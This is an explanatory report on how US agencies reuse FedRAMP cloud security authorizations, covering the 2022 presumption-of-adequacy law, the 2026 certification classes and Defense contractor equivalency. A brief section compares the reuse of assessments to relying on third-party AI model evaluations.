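# Reuse of security authorizations across US agencies, FedRAMP equivalency for defense contractors, and shared reliance on AI evaluations

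## What a security authorization is and what it means to reuse one

A security authorization is a decision by a senior official of a US federal agency to let a computer system run and to take responsibility for what may go wrong with it. Every federal information system needs one before it goes into service. The signed decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO), and the person who signs it is called the authorizing official.

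In a cloud service, a company runs computing, storage or software for many customers over a network. If fifty agencies want the same service, each may examine the company's machines separately. To avoid this duplication, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, founded the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, in 2011. The General Services Administration runs the program and calls its approach "do once, use many times", according to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Under this approach, which officials call reuse, someone assesses the service once, and each agency that wants it issues its own ATO based on that assessment.

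### Controls, tests and a signature

The rules for authorizations come from Circular A-130 (2016), a White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) policy that FedRAMP, in its 2026 guidance, still tells agencies to follow. An agency first assigns a system an impact level based on how much harm would follow if the system's information leaked, was changed without permission or became unavailable. Low means limited harm to the agency's operations, assets or people, Moderate means serious harm, and High means severe or catastrophic harm. GAO lists law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems as typical High systems. About 76 percent of the FedRAMP authorizations that the 24 largest agencies were using in April 2023 were Moderate.

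Each level has a baseline, a minimum set of security controls. A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or logging what administrators do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, publishes the controls and baselines in its Special Publication 800-53 series. Agencies then tailor the baseline to their own circumstances. Under Circular A-130, two agencies can apply the same NIST guidance, reach different solutions, and both comply. This flexibility is reasonable for an agency protecting its own system, but it makes another agency's work harder to reuse. FedRAMP reduces this difficulty by setting one version of each baseline for all cloud services.

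In 2026, FedRAMP replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" because people confused its own finding about a service with an agency's ATO. It also replaced its three levels with four classes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, matches Classes B, C and D to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, with a new Class A for services working toward a higher class. The match is loose because, under FedRAMP's 2026 definitions, a class measures how much assurance the provider supplies, and an agency still has to categorize its own system.

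An independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP tests whether the cloud provider built the controls its documents describe and whether those controls produce the intended results. The provider usually hires and pays the assessor; one provider told GAO that its assessor had cost about $367,000. Until 2026 the official term was third-party assessment organization, or 3PAO. FedRAMP dropped it partly because the same companies were assessing some customers and advising others under a single label. FedRAMP asks assessors to inspect the running service, watch live processes and question engineers, since documents alone are not proof that a safeguard works. Letting providers choose and pay their own assessors is an obvious weak point, so FedRAMP controls who may do the job and keeps the role of final assessor for itself.

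The results go into the security package, which traditionally has four parts:

- The system security plan, in which the provider describes the system and its controls.
- The security assessment plan, in which the assessor sets out what it will test.
- The security assessment report, with the assessor's findings.
- The plan of action and milestones, or POA&M, the provider's dated list of gaps it has still to fix.

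A service that FedRAMP certifies directly under the 2026 rules no longer needs a separate assessment plan and report. The provider keeps summaries of the assessor's findings with the rest of its security record, and the assessor must check that the provider has not changed their meaning.

A system is not authorized until an official signs a decision based on its authorization package. Circular A-130 allows only federal personnel to sign, and the signer must either oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work it supports. If the system holds personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package first, and the head of the agency settles any disagreement between that official and the signer. The acceptance of risk does not pass automatically to the signer's successor. Even if the system has not changed, a new authorizing official reads the current package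 and then signs a new decision, sets new conditions, or reopens the authorization.

### What one agency can take from another

"Reuse" runs together three acts, and much confusion about FedRAMP goes away once they are apart.

A second agency can reuse the evidence from an assessment. It can read the assessor's record of server scans and interviews with engineers instead of paying for another round of tests.

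An agency can also reuse a judgment about the evidence, namely that the assessor tested the right things competently and that the results meet the baseline. This goes further than reusing the evidence alone, because the agency accepts someone else's view of whether the testing was sound instead of reading the test report and forming its own.

The second agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk. That decision depends on what it will store, how it will set up the service, and how much risk it can tolerate, none of which can be determined from evidence about the provider.

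Under what Circular A-130 calls a leveraged authorization, a federal agency may accept "some or all of the information" in a package that another agency has produced. The package contains the assessor's conclusions as well as the raw results, so the agency can reuse both. It must then determine the risk to itself, considering how old the results are, how its own environment differs, how sensitive its information is and how much risk it will accept. It may also negotiate for extra protection.

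An agency that reuses an authorization must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's *Reusing Authorizations for Cloud Products*, a short guide for agencies that predates the 2026 rules, says the circular requires each agency to authorize individually and explicitly accept the risk. Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Sponsoring Agency's Roles & Responsibilities* (2022), a technology vendor's handout, says the first agency's ATO "is not a government-wide risk acceptance." In a passage of its risk management guide that Rise8 reproduces, NIST uses a separate term, authorization to use, for a customer organization's decision to accept another organization's package, but the customer still makes that decision itself.

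Joint authorization comes closest to an exception. Officials from several agencies can authorize one system together and share responsibility for it, but under the circular the arrangement lasts only while all of them agree. These officials do not accept risk on behalf of agencies that did not take part.

Of the three, the judgment leaves the most room for dispute. The circular's passage on leveraged authorizations lists what a borrowing agency should weigh but does not specify how deep its review must go. One security office might read the summary and the list of open gaps, while another rechecks every control, and both could say they had followed the policy. A 2022 law limited this discretion by requiring agencies to presume a FedRAMP assessment adequate unless they can show a need for more.

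### One service, two agencies

In a hypothetical case, a provider sells a document-storage service, and agency A wants to keep building-inspection reports in it. No agency has authorized the service yet, so A takes it through the whole process. The provider finishes its security plan and hires an assessor. The assessor plans the tests with A's input, runs them and reports the results, and the provider lists the gaps it has not yet closed. A's staff review the package and question both companies, and then A's authorizing official signs the authorization. FedRAMP's office then reviews the assessment plan and report, has the provider fix any remaining problems, and lists the service in the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public catalogue.

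Some months later agency B wants the same service for its employees' medical-leave files. Under FedRAMP's reuse guide it proceeds like this:

1. B finds the service in the Marketplace, fills in an access request and signs a non-disclosure agreement. It can then see the security package for 60 days, and can ask for further periods of 30 days.
2. B's security staff review the package and the provider's monitoring reports. They commission no new tests of the provider's servers.
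3. They turn to the customer responsibility matrix, a document that divides the controls between provider and customer. The provider encrypts the disks and patches the servers. B has to connect its own login system, decide who may share files outside the agency and send activity logs to its own security team.
4. They decide whether B's kind of data calls for anything more from the provider.
5. B's authorizing official signs an ATO, and B sends a copy of the letter to FedRAMP. That gives B permanent access to the package.
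6. B reads the provider's monitoring reports every month, ideally in a group with the other agencies that use the service.

B has saved the cost and time of an assessment, which is the main benefit of reuse, but it still has to judge the risks for itself. Suppose the package shows that the provider is late in fixing a flaw in its file-sharing feature. Agency A could accept that because it was going to publish its inspection reports anyway. B is storing medical details and has to consult its privacy official before it relies on the package at all. It might switch the feature off, wait for the repair or choose another service, and its decision would be as sound as A's even though both agencies had the same evidence.

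FedRAMP's 2026 guidance changes what the two agencies sign by telling agencies never to issue a standalone ATO for a cloud service. B would instead authorize its own leave-records system, with the storage service as one component, and its security plan would cover only what B configures, operates or relies on. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* also changes the order of the steps. B should first decide what it needs to protect and choose its controls, and only then review providers' packages to see which service fits. It then configures the service and tests its own part, checking whether the logs arrive, the settings hold and staff can carry out a recovery. Under FedRAMP's 2026 rules for agencies, B must still complete its ATO before using the service and must still send FedRAMP the letter.

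This account is clearer about who is responsible for what. Under the older practice of authorizing the service itself, people could easily assume that A and B were signing the same thing and that the second signature was a formality.

### Contractors and controlled unclassified information

Contractors also hold a great deal of sensitive government information, much of it controlled unclassified information (CUI). The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the online text of the federal regulation, defines CUI as information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. The definition excludes classified information and any company records that neither came from the government nor were made for it. Section 2002.14 of the regulation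 rates ordinary CUI at no less than Moderate for confidentiality, which is why the Moderate baseline matters so much to contractors.

A machine shop that makes brackets for a military aircraft might receive drawings marked as CUI from the Defense Department, which recent official documents call the Department of War, and keep them in a commercial cloud account. No authorizing official signs for that account, because the agency process covers only federal information systems, which are those that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organization uses or operates on the agency's behalf. Under the CUI regulation, a company acts on an agency's behalf only if its handling of federal information is not incidental to supplying a product or service. The shop's file storage is incidental to supplying brackets. If the department had hired the shop to run a parts database for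 it, the database would be a federal system and would need an ATO.

FedRAMP has the same limit. Its scope comes from a 2024 OMB memorandum, M-24-15, which covers cloud services that handle federal information on behalf of an agency. A provider whose only customers are contractors cannot simply apply for certification, because FedRAMP certifies services that several agencies will use, either directly or inside another cloud service. The alternative is equivalency, but FedRAMP's *Cloud Service Providers* page says the program "does not support or provide 'equivalency'" and refers questions about it to the Department of War.

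The agency is still accountable for the drawings under Circular A-130, which covers federal information even on equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract. But the CUI regulation binds private companies only through agreements, so the agency has to protect the information through a contract rather than an ATO. The Defense Department did this with its own test, FedRAMP equivalency, for cloud services that hold contractors' CUI without a FedRAMP Moderate authorization.

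### The same question about AI

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software or whether it refuses to help someone make a weapon. The developer may run the test, or an outside body may run or check it, which makes it a verified evaluation. Often the result is used by a third organization, such as a ministry deciding whether its staff may use a model or a hospital deciding whether to buy access to one. This organization is a relying party, and its position is roughly that of agency B. It can reuse the test results, and perhaps someone else's judgment that the test was good, but it bears the risk of using the model on its own data and for its own purposes. How much it can safely reuse depends on whether AI testing has counterparts to what agency B could rely on: an agreed baseline, a vetted assessor, and a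 package that an outsider can read.

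## 2011–2021: the plan to assess once, and why agencies kept checking again

Before FedRAMP, agencies often authorized identical systems in inconsistent ways, according to *The Future of FedRAMP* (2020), a report by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. GAO recommended that the General Services Administration (GSA) consider a shared process, and reported that GSA had drafted one by October 2011.

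### The 2011 memorandum

On December 8, 2011, OMB adopted a shared process as government policy. In *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*, VanRoekel (2011), the federal chief information officer, promised that FedRAMP would reduce "duplicative efforts, inconsistencies and cost inefficiencies." He told agencies to use the program whenever they authorized a cloud service, to treat its requirements as their baseline, and to write those requirements into their contracts. Services already in use had two years from the program's start in June 2012 to comply. Every April, each agency's chief information officer and chief financial officer had to certify a list of the cloud services that could not meet the requirements, with reasons and proposed solutions. The main exemption was for a private cloud that an agency kept inside a federal building only for its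 own use.

VanRoekel made the common standard compulsory but left reuse of other agencies' work optional, which explains a good deal of what happened over the next ten years. He wrote that agencies "can" draw on the packages in a shared repository, and he did not change their existing legal duties. An agency could therefore take a package from the repository, repeat every test in it against FedRAMP's baseline, and still comply with the memorandum. In its 2012 operating plan, FedRAMP expected agencies to issue their own ATOs "without conducting duplicative assessments," but VanRoekel had given nobody the job of enforcing this.

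### Two routes to an authorization

VanRoekel's memorandum also set up the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA. A provider could take its service to the board or find an agency willing to sponsor it.

The board accepted few services. According to FedRAMP's *Get Authorized*, a 2020 guide for providers, the program aimed to select 12 providers a year for the board, and the only mandatory criterion was demand from a wide variety of agencies. A selected provider had 60 days to pass a readiness check by an independent assessor, unless it had already passed one. The board decided whether to go ahead after the usual full assessment and a kick-off meeting. Its reviewers then examined the package in depth while the provider sent new scan results every month. The provider received a provisional authorization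 once it had fixed the problems they found.

Jack Wilmer, the Defense Department's deputy chief information officer for cybersecurity, explained the low number at a July 2019 hearing. He said the board had to keep monitoring every service it authorized, so each approval permanently added to its workload (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *To the Cloud! The Cloudy Role of FedRAMP in IT Modernization*, 2019).

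Most providers took the sponsor route, which agency A followed for its document-storage service. By 2020, that route accounted for roughly 70 percent of initial authorizations, according to *Reforming FedRAMP* (McLaughlin, 2020), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank.

A second agency learned different things from the two routes. A provisional authorization meant that security staff from three departments had studied the package and approved the service's overall level of risk, but FedRAMP said it was "not a risk acceptance." A sponsor's ATO meant that the sponsor had accepted the risk, but only for its own use of the service.

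This made the sponsor's decision harder for other agencies to reuse. Joseph Klimavicz, the Justice Department's chief information officer, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that agencies adapted some controls to their own circumstances and accepted the risk of weaknesses in others. The remaining risks differed between agencies, and agencies did not document them consistently. A second agency could not always tell whether the sponsor had approved a control because it worked or because the sponsor had accepted its weaknesses.

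Anil Cheriyan, who ran the GSA division that housed FedRAMP, said at the same hearing that his staff regarded the two kinds of authorization as equivalent, but agencies apparently did not. McLaughlin calculated that an average of nearly nine agencies relied on each board authorization, compared with fewer than three for each agency ATO, and he inferred that agencies trusted the board significantly more. He acknowledged that some of the gap could come from agencies buying niche products. The board also chose services that many agencies already wanted, so its authorizations would have had more users even if agencies had trusted both routes equally. The figures are consistent with a difference in trust but do not measure its size.

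### The record by 2019

The July 2019 hearing was partly a review of whether the plan had worked. Gerry Connolly, the Virginia Democrat who chaired it, recalled that officials had expected an authorization to take about six months and cost about $250,000. Will Ackerly, co-founder of a small data-protection company called Virtru, testified that his company's authorization, sponsored by the Federal Communications Commission, had taken 20 months and cost $1.6 million. He estimated that keeping it cost perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 a year. A small company might pay for one authorization to reach the whole government, but it could hardly pay for another at every agency.

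Connolly also cited the Trump administration's own cloud strategy, published the month before, which attributed significant duplication to a lack of "reciprocity," the officials' word for accepting one another's authorizations. He had heard of a company that won the board's approval, only for a Pentagon office to tell it to apply all over again. Defense One's report on the hearing, *Pentagon Will Default To Trusting Other Agencies’ Cloud Security Assessments*, called the sharing of authorizations "scant" over the program's eight years. Cheriyan was more positive and said that agencies had reused each product eight times on average. Both accounts could be right, because that average counts the agencies that used a package but not how much of the work they repeated.

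Wilmer could not speak to Connolly's story about the Pentagon, but he assured him that such things no longer happened. Within a month, he said, the department would issue a general provisional authorization for every service assessed at FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, so providers would no longer have to wait for a separate Defense Department decision. This promise was narrower than Defense One's headline about it suggests, because it covered only public Defense Department data. For CUI, the department would still require 38 controls beyond the 325 in the Moderate baseline. Still, the vast majority of the department's provisional authorizations were for public data, so the change removed a step from most cases.

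Connolly and Mark Meadows, the subcommittee's senior Republican, were also preparing a bill. Nextgov's *Connolly pushing for new FedRAMP bill* (2019) reports that their 2018 attempt did not get out of the House. The House passed the new version in February 2020. It would have required agencies to look for an existing authorization before starting their own and to presume an earlier assessment adequate, an idea that Congress enacted in 2022.

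Five months after the hearing, GAO published an audit of the program. Of the 24 large agencies it surveyed, 15 said they did not always use FedRAMP to authorize cloud services. One of the 15 reported 90 services authorized outside the program, and the other 14 reported a combined 157, according to Nextgov's *Audit* (2019). In GAO's 2018 surveys, 31 of 47 providers said that agencies had used services of theirs that FedRAMP had not authorized, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP seeing more adoption but gaps in implementation*. Over the same period, agencies' use of FedRAMP authorizations more than doubled.

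The agencies mostly cited a lack of suitable authorized providers. Two told GAO they could not find one that met their needs. An official at a third said the process took too much labor, compliance cost providers too much, and providers would not attempt it without enough federal customers. FedRAMP's office blamed misperceptions of the program and a shortage of staff and money at agencies.

GAO also blamed OMB, which had required agencies to use FedRAMP but never checked whether they did. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. According to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019), OMB's lawyers replied that no mechanism existed to enforce compliance and that GAO's surveys and interviews measured perceptions more than the program's effectiveness. The second objection is somewhat persuasive about the explanations agencies gave, but much less so about a count of services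 they admitted to using. OMB began asking for quarterly reports only in fiscal year 2023. Nine agencies then reported using unauthorized services, and in January 2024 GAO still considered its recommendation unfulfilled.

GAO showed that many agencies ignored the compulsory part of VanRoekel's policy. This does not prove that agencies distrusted one another, though it is often read that way, because an agency that uses a service outside FedRAMP may have had no earlier FedRAMP assessment to rely on. The evidence on repeated reviews is less systematic and comes mainly from testimony and interviews.

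### Why agencies checked again

Agencies and their critics gave several reasons for repeating reviews. Repeating work is justified when the earlier assessment left something out or got something wrong, and only to the extent needed to fill that gap. If an agency's reason would apply even to a perfect package, the repeat review is closer to habit.

**Personal accountability.** An authorizing official answers for a breach no matter who tested the system. Jonathan Berroya of the Internet Association, a trade group, told the House Committee on Oversight and Reform that reciprocity was lacking at least partly because each agency's chief information officer had to issue a separate authorization. Connolly had heard officials say they would not endanger their compliance with FISMA, the federal information security law, by relying on FedRAMP, and he suspected this was sometimes an excuse. Klimavicz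 replied that he had not heard the argument in five years in his job, and Jose Arrieta, the Health and Human Services chief information officer, said he had not heard it in his 50 days. Both men were speaking in public to Connolly, the author of the reform bill, so their answers are weak evidence.

The duty justifies reading the package carefully before signing, but not rerunning the tests, because a service does not become less secure when a different official has to answer for it. An official may still want a new review, because having ordered one is a useful defense after a breach, while a quick approval earns little credit. Wilmer told the committee that reuse already carried a "massive incentive" because it spared his department so much work. Reuse does help the department, but the official who signs does not necessarily benefit.

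The Pentagon's record suggests that being accountable for a system does not by itself force officials to repeat a review. Wilmer said that 120 of the department's roughly 140 cloud authorizations had required no additional Defense Department work, even though its officials also answer for their systems and Defense One describes the department as one of the most risk-averse in the government.

**Different data and missions** are the best reason for checking again. FedRAMP's baseline covers a typical system at a given impact level, and an agency that faces unusual threats may need more. The Defense Department, for example, limited its second review to the 38 controls it had added and accepted the existing results for the other 325. Wilmer said that the department's own process took one to six weeks on top of FedRAMP's, depending on the system's sensitivity and complexity. A special mission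 does not justify reassessing the whole baseline.

Lynn Martin of VMware, a software company, described a related kind of repetition. VMware offered the same layer of software on several other companies' clouds, and in her experience each combination went through the process from the beginning. Reviewers did need to check each new cloud and its connection to the software, but they could have started from the earlier assessment of the software itself.

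**Many agencies feared that the first agency had missed something**, according to Defense One. GAO's audit of authorizations at GSA, Health and Human Services, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the US Agency for International Development gave them some grounds. GAO later recalled that all four had the main documents, but had not always put the required information in their security plans or summarized the results of control tests in their assessment reports. The EPA disputed most of the recommendations addressed to it and said that the system GAO had chosen was not in production.

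Four agencies are a small sample, and a badly written report does not mean that a safeguard has failed. But a second agency cannot rely on a test result that the report leaves out. It can ask the assessor for the missing result, and test that control itself if none exists. General suspicion is harder to defend, because FedRAMP's office had recognized the assessors and checked the sponsors' packages so that each agency would not have to. McLaughlin reports that some agencies even hesitated to use an authorization from another group within the same agency.

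**Agencies may also have checked again because packages were hard to use or out of date.** A provider might have to fill in as many as 33 documents, totaling more than 1,000 pages, and the parties exchanged comments on them by email. Staff who could not find an answer in the documents might well have preferred to ask the provider again. The evidence that packages were out of date is weaker. GAO found that agencies had to gather and assess much of the monitoring data by hand, which made it difficult to know a service's current condition. Cloud providers change their systems often, so an agency is right to worry about an old report. The sensible remedy is to ask for the latest scans and the current list of unfixed gaps. New testing makes sense if the provider cannot supply them or has changed the service substantially since the assessment.

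**Local policy.** FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* told providers that agencies could add their own procedures to FedRAMP's requirements. McLaughlin mentions agencies that also made providers go through an in-house compliance tool. The Defense Department had the clearest rule of this kind. A January 2016 instruction required every commercial cloud service to obtain a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, and an ATO from the office that would use the service. According to a column in the trade magazine FCW (2016), a service needed both regardless of any authorizations it already held.

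The office using a service issued its own ATO because each office ordinarily has to accept its own risk. The department's extra provisional authorization is harder to justify for public data. The best evidence against it is that the department granted 120 of them with no additional work, then decided to replace them with a single general approval. When a local rule reflects a real difference in data or threats, that difference is the only reason to respect it.

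Cheriyan's answer to the problem was largely education. He told the committee that his staff had trained more than 12,500 people in government and industry and wanted to correct misperceptions about the program. Training can help officials who do not know that a package exists or what it covers, but it does little for those who know and would still feel safer with a new review.

### Whether to make reuse compulsory

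This is why McLaughlin thought the Connolly–Meadows bill was too weak. It would have required agencies to presume an earlier assessment was adequate, but it had no clear means of enforcement, and some agencies had a history of disregarding FedRAMP's rules. He proposed that an agency should need an exemption from FedRAMP's office to make a provider produce a separate security package. The agency would have to explain why the existing assessments were inadequate for its own risk review. The office would learn which agencies were departing from the common standard and might discover practices that FedRAMP ought to adopt for everyone.

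There is a good economic argument for a requirement like this. An agency that demands a new package pays for some staff time, but the provider pays for most of the documents and tests, so the agency has little incentive to ask whether the extra work is worth its cost. Having to write down a reason would at least make it consider the question.

Opponents could reply that an official who carries a risk must be free to refuse it. The Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, a panel of government and industry members, later made this argument against a related proposal, an OMB draft policy that would have let FedRAMP's office accept risk provisionally. The committee objected that this conflicted with FISMA, which places risk acceptance on agencies' chief information officers (FSCAC, 2023).

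That objection does not defeat McLaughlin's proposal as written, because each agency would still have reviewed the risk and signed its own ATO. An official who disliked what the package showed could still have declined the service, and would have lost only the power to order a new package without giving a reason.

The proposal is weaker on what happens when FedRAMP's office refuses an exemption. An official who sincerely believes the evidence is insufficient must then sign anyway or give up a service the agency may badly need, yet the office would not answer for a breach at that agency. This veto is harder to reconcile with the official's responsibility than a duty to give reasons would be. The office was also poorly placed to judge many requests quickly, since by McLaughlin's own account it was short of staff and had only seven employees in 2017.

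Other reformers wanted agencies to disagree less in the first place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law suggested grouping agencies with similar risk profiles, so that each could more easily accept the others' ATOs. McLaughlin wanted to add three chief information officers to the board and hold monthly meetings where agencies would compare their assessment methods. Berroya went furthest and suggested making FedRAMP's requirements a maximum instead of a minimum. An agency running a short trial could then ask for less, but no agency could ask for more. Taken literally, this would have ruled out the Defense Department's 38 additional controls as well as the needless repetition.

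## 2022–2026: the law presumes an authorization adequate, and FedRAMP begins to certify directly

The FedRAMP Authorization Act became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense authorization bill. Until then FedRAMP had rested on VanRoekel's memorandum, under which agencies could repeat as much of one another's work as they liked. The act legally required agencies to presume an earlier assessment adequate, an idea from the Connolly–Meadows bill.

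### What an agency must accept

The duty is in section 3613 of title 44 of the US Code. In the official online text, govinfo's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the assessment and other materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate." An agency must now treat the testing as good enough unless someone shows a reason not to. It must also check whether a FedRAMP authorization exists before starting work on one, use the existing assessments "to the extent practicable," and send FedRAMP a copy of its ATO letter.

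An agency can impose additional security requirements if its head determines that there is a "demonstrable need" for them. Congress did not define the phrase, but it tied the power to "a particular control implementation," which suggests that the agency must name a control and say what more it needs. A note to OMB's later guidance, in the copy that FedRAMP publishes, gives the example of extra controls needed to comply with a law that applies to the agency's own use of the service. The Defense Department's 38 additional controls for CUI look like such a need, but wanting the other 325 controls tested again does not.

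An agency can also reject the package itself if it finds the information "wholly or substantially deficient" for authorizing the service. The agency head must then record the reasons in the new package. Under section 3610, a new body, the FedRAMP Board, must review such findings periodically.

The presumption applies only to the testing. Section 3613 preserves each agency's responsibilities under FISMA, so each agency still decides whether to accept the risk. Agency B, with its medical-leave files, could no longer order a new test of the provider's disk encryption merely because its own staff had not watched the first one, but it could still reject the service.

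Congress required agencies only to give reasons, while McLaughlin's proposal would also have required permission from FedRAMP's office. Without a permission requirement, the duty is easy to evade. Section 3613 contains no penalty, the phrase "to the extent practicable" gives agencies wide latitude, and an agency that sends a provider a long list of questions may never describe them as new requirements.

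### The end of the Joint Authorization Board

OMB took nineteen months to issue the guidance that the Act called for. Memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), rescinded the 2011 memorandum and, with it, the Joint Authorization Board. Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, argued that the old design no longer suited the market. FedRAMP began when agencies mostly wanted to rent computing infrastructure, for which a large agency needs only a few suppliers, but the same agency might use hundreds of specialized software services. After thirteen years FedRAMP had a little over 300 offerings, and Young wanted "many thousands." The board had aimed to take on 12 providers a year, far too few to reach that number.

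The FedRAMP Board that replaced it is a different kind of body, despite the similar name. Its members are federal technology leaders whom OMB appoints. They set the requirements for authorizations, but Young did not expect them to approve individual packages. That work went to agencies and to FedRAMP's own office:

- **Agency authorization.** One agency assesses a service and signs, as sponsors had always done, or several agencies do so jointly. Any group of agencies can form for this purpose. Young thought joint authorization suited the most widely used services, because an outage at one of them would hit many agencies at once, a risk that no single agency's impact level reflects.
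- **Program authorization.** FedRAMP's director signs, and no agency has to sponsor the service. Young intended this for services that lack a sponsor but that a number of agencies could reasonably be expected to use. FedRAMP can also use it to centralize oversight of services that many agencies have already adopted.

Young made the director responsible for ensuring that agency authorizations "can reasonably support the presumption of adequacy." This is relevant to Klimavicz's complaint that a sponsor's approval could hide weaknesses the sponsor had chosen to tolerate. The Act could have made this worse by requiring everyone to presume such packages adequate. Under the memorandum, each authorizing official decides what risk is acceptable for their agency, while the director decides this for anything that carries FedRAMP's name.

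Young also set limits on the presumption. It holds only for systems at or below the impact level of the authorization, so an agency with a High system cannot rely on a Moderate package alone. It lapses if the provider stops meeting its monitoring obligations. The presumption also extends to a service that forms part of another cloud service, which addresses VMware's complaint about starting over on every new cloud. If an agency wants extra work, the director decides whether FedRAMP will spend its own resources on it, but the agency can still do the work itself if the director declines.

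### Certification without a sponsor

FedRAMP could not do much with the new power while it had a backlog of old applications. According to FedRAMP (2025), the program moved nearly its entire staff onto the backlog and cut the time for final review to under 30 days. Meanwhile, a small team worked on a replacement process. GSA announced a new direction for the program on March 21, 2025, and the replacement became known as FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP calls the older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST controls.

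Under Rev5, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control. Under 20x, it has to meet a set of Key Security Indicators, which are security results it should be able to demonstrate from its running systems. These include phishing-resistant logins, logging of changes, and protection of network traffic. For example, a Rev5 provider might describe its login policy in a few paragraphs and have an assessor check a sample of accounts. A 20x provider might instead run a daily query that lists any account without the required protection. The assessor would then check whether the query covers every account and whether the provider is interpreting the result correctly.

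Twenty-six services joined the first 20x pilot, which FedRAMP (2025) notes was more than the Joint Authorization Board had processed in its last four years. The comparison is a little unfair to the board, because the pilot tested the undemanding Low level and the figure includes services that took part but did not pass. The turnout does show that providers would take part once they no longer had to find a sponsor. 20x has no sponsored version. FedRAMP itself assesses the evidence and certifies the service, and agencies become involved afterwards.

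Some providers had invested in Rev5 and then lost their sponsoring agency. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route for them, too, to be certified without an agency sponsor.

### Classes A to D and the Consolidated Rules

The Marketplace switched from "authorization" to "certification," and from impact levels to Classes A to D, on May 4, 2026, according to FedRAMP's list of changes (FedRAMP, 2026). The new term suits direct certification, because "authorization" is misleading when the director approves a service that no agency has yet used. The statute still says "authorization," but FedRAMP treats a certification as carrying the same presumption of adequacy.

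The Consolidated Rules for 2026 followed on June 24 and gathered the program's requirements in one place. They are valid until the end of 2028. According to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, they become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, except for individual rules with their own dates. The rules also retire the system security plan and the POA&M for Rev5 providers.

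FedRAMP's rules for agencies turn the presumption of adequacy into an instruction. In the public preview of May 2026, FedRAMP wrote that agencies "MUST NOT place additional security requirements" on a certified service beyond FedRAMP's own, unless the head of the agency or an authorized delegate determines that there is a demonstrable need. FedRAMP had marked that page as needing review, so the final wording may differ. Agencies may ask a provider to clarify its evidence without such a determination. If they request information beyond what FedRAMP requires, they must notify FedRAMP by email.

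The email is a modest measure, but it addresses the evasion that section 3613 left open. An agency that never calls its questions "requirements" still has to report them, so FedRAMP can learn which agencies keep asking and what they ask for. The word "delegate" is less encouraging. Congress gave the power to find a demonstrable need to the head of the agency, who is unlikely to use it casually. If the delegate is the security officer who wanted the extra test in the first place, the finding could become routine paperwork.

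The preview also encouraged agencies to share their reasons for accepting risks. If sponsors had done this in 2019, Klimavicz would have had fewer complaints. But FedRAMP only recommended it, and busy security offices tend to skip recommendations.

### Accepting audits from outside government

FedRAMP might itself rely on assessments done by others, as agencies can rely on FedRAMP's. Young had asked it to set criteria for accepting well-known outside frameworks, and even to let some certifications serve as a full authorization where appropriate. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* proposed a cautious first step toward accepting them.

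The case for it was mostly financial. A service that 500 employees use at $10 a month each brings in $60,000 a year. FedRAMP pointed out that the profit on that would pay only a fraction of one security engineer's salary, and that an agency would not spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing a tool for a single office. Staff therefore went without small, useful services, or agencies ran their own pilots outside FedRAMP, where other agencies could not reuse the work.

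The proposal listed six kinds of existing assessment:

- SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an accounting firm examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time.
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.
- HITRUST, a certification scheme with roots in health care.
- GovRAMP, a program similar to FedRAMP for state and local governments.
- CMMC Level 2, from the Defense Department's program for checking contractors' own security.
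- FedRAMP Ready, the result of FedRAMP's own readiness check.

A provider with one of these would match its audit to at least 13 Key Security Indicators and hand over the full audit materials. Where the audit did not clearly address an indicator, the provider could supply new information if it disclosed that no independent party had checked it. It would not need an assessor recognized by FedRAMP. The provider would get a temporary status, lasting one year from its first agency ATO, so that agencies could try the service on work of little or no sensitivity.

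FedRAMP announced the outcome in March in *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026), and the temporary status became Class A. At first FedRAMP would accept only SOC 2 Type II, adding other frameworks according to demand, so a CMMC Level 2 certificate did not yet help. Providers got two years instead of one to move to a higher class, and could meet the deadline by scheduling an independent assessment for one. FedRAMP also stated, "No reciprocity is intended or will be granted in this process."

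SOC 2 was an odd starting point because commenters had raised concerns about the quality and reliability of these audits, which FedRAMP acknowledged. FedRAMP chose it because agencies already relied on it more than on any other outside framework when they ran pilots. It defended the choice by saying that Class A is a stepping stone, and that stricter testing would come before an agency used a service for anything beyond a negligible or low-risk pilot.

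That is reasonable as long as pilots do not turn into permanent use. FedRAMP weakened its protection against this by dropping a separate recommendation that agencies keep to pilots and very low-risk uses, and advising them instead to add compensating controls if they went further. An agency may find it hard to take away a tool that its staff have used happily for two years. The statute does not provide a safeguard either, because section 3613 attaches the presumption of adequacy to a FedRAMP authorization without excepting the lighter ones. An official with a Class A package should read the audit itself, as the original proposal recommended.

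### AI products and the closing of Rev5

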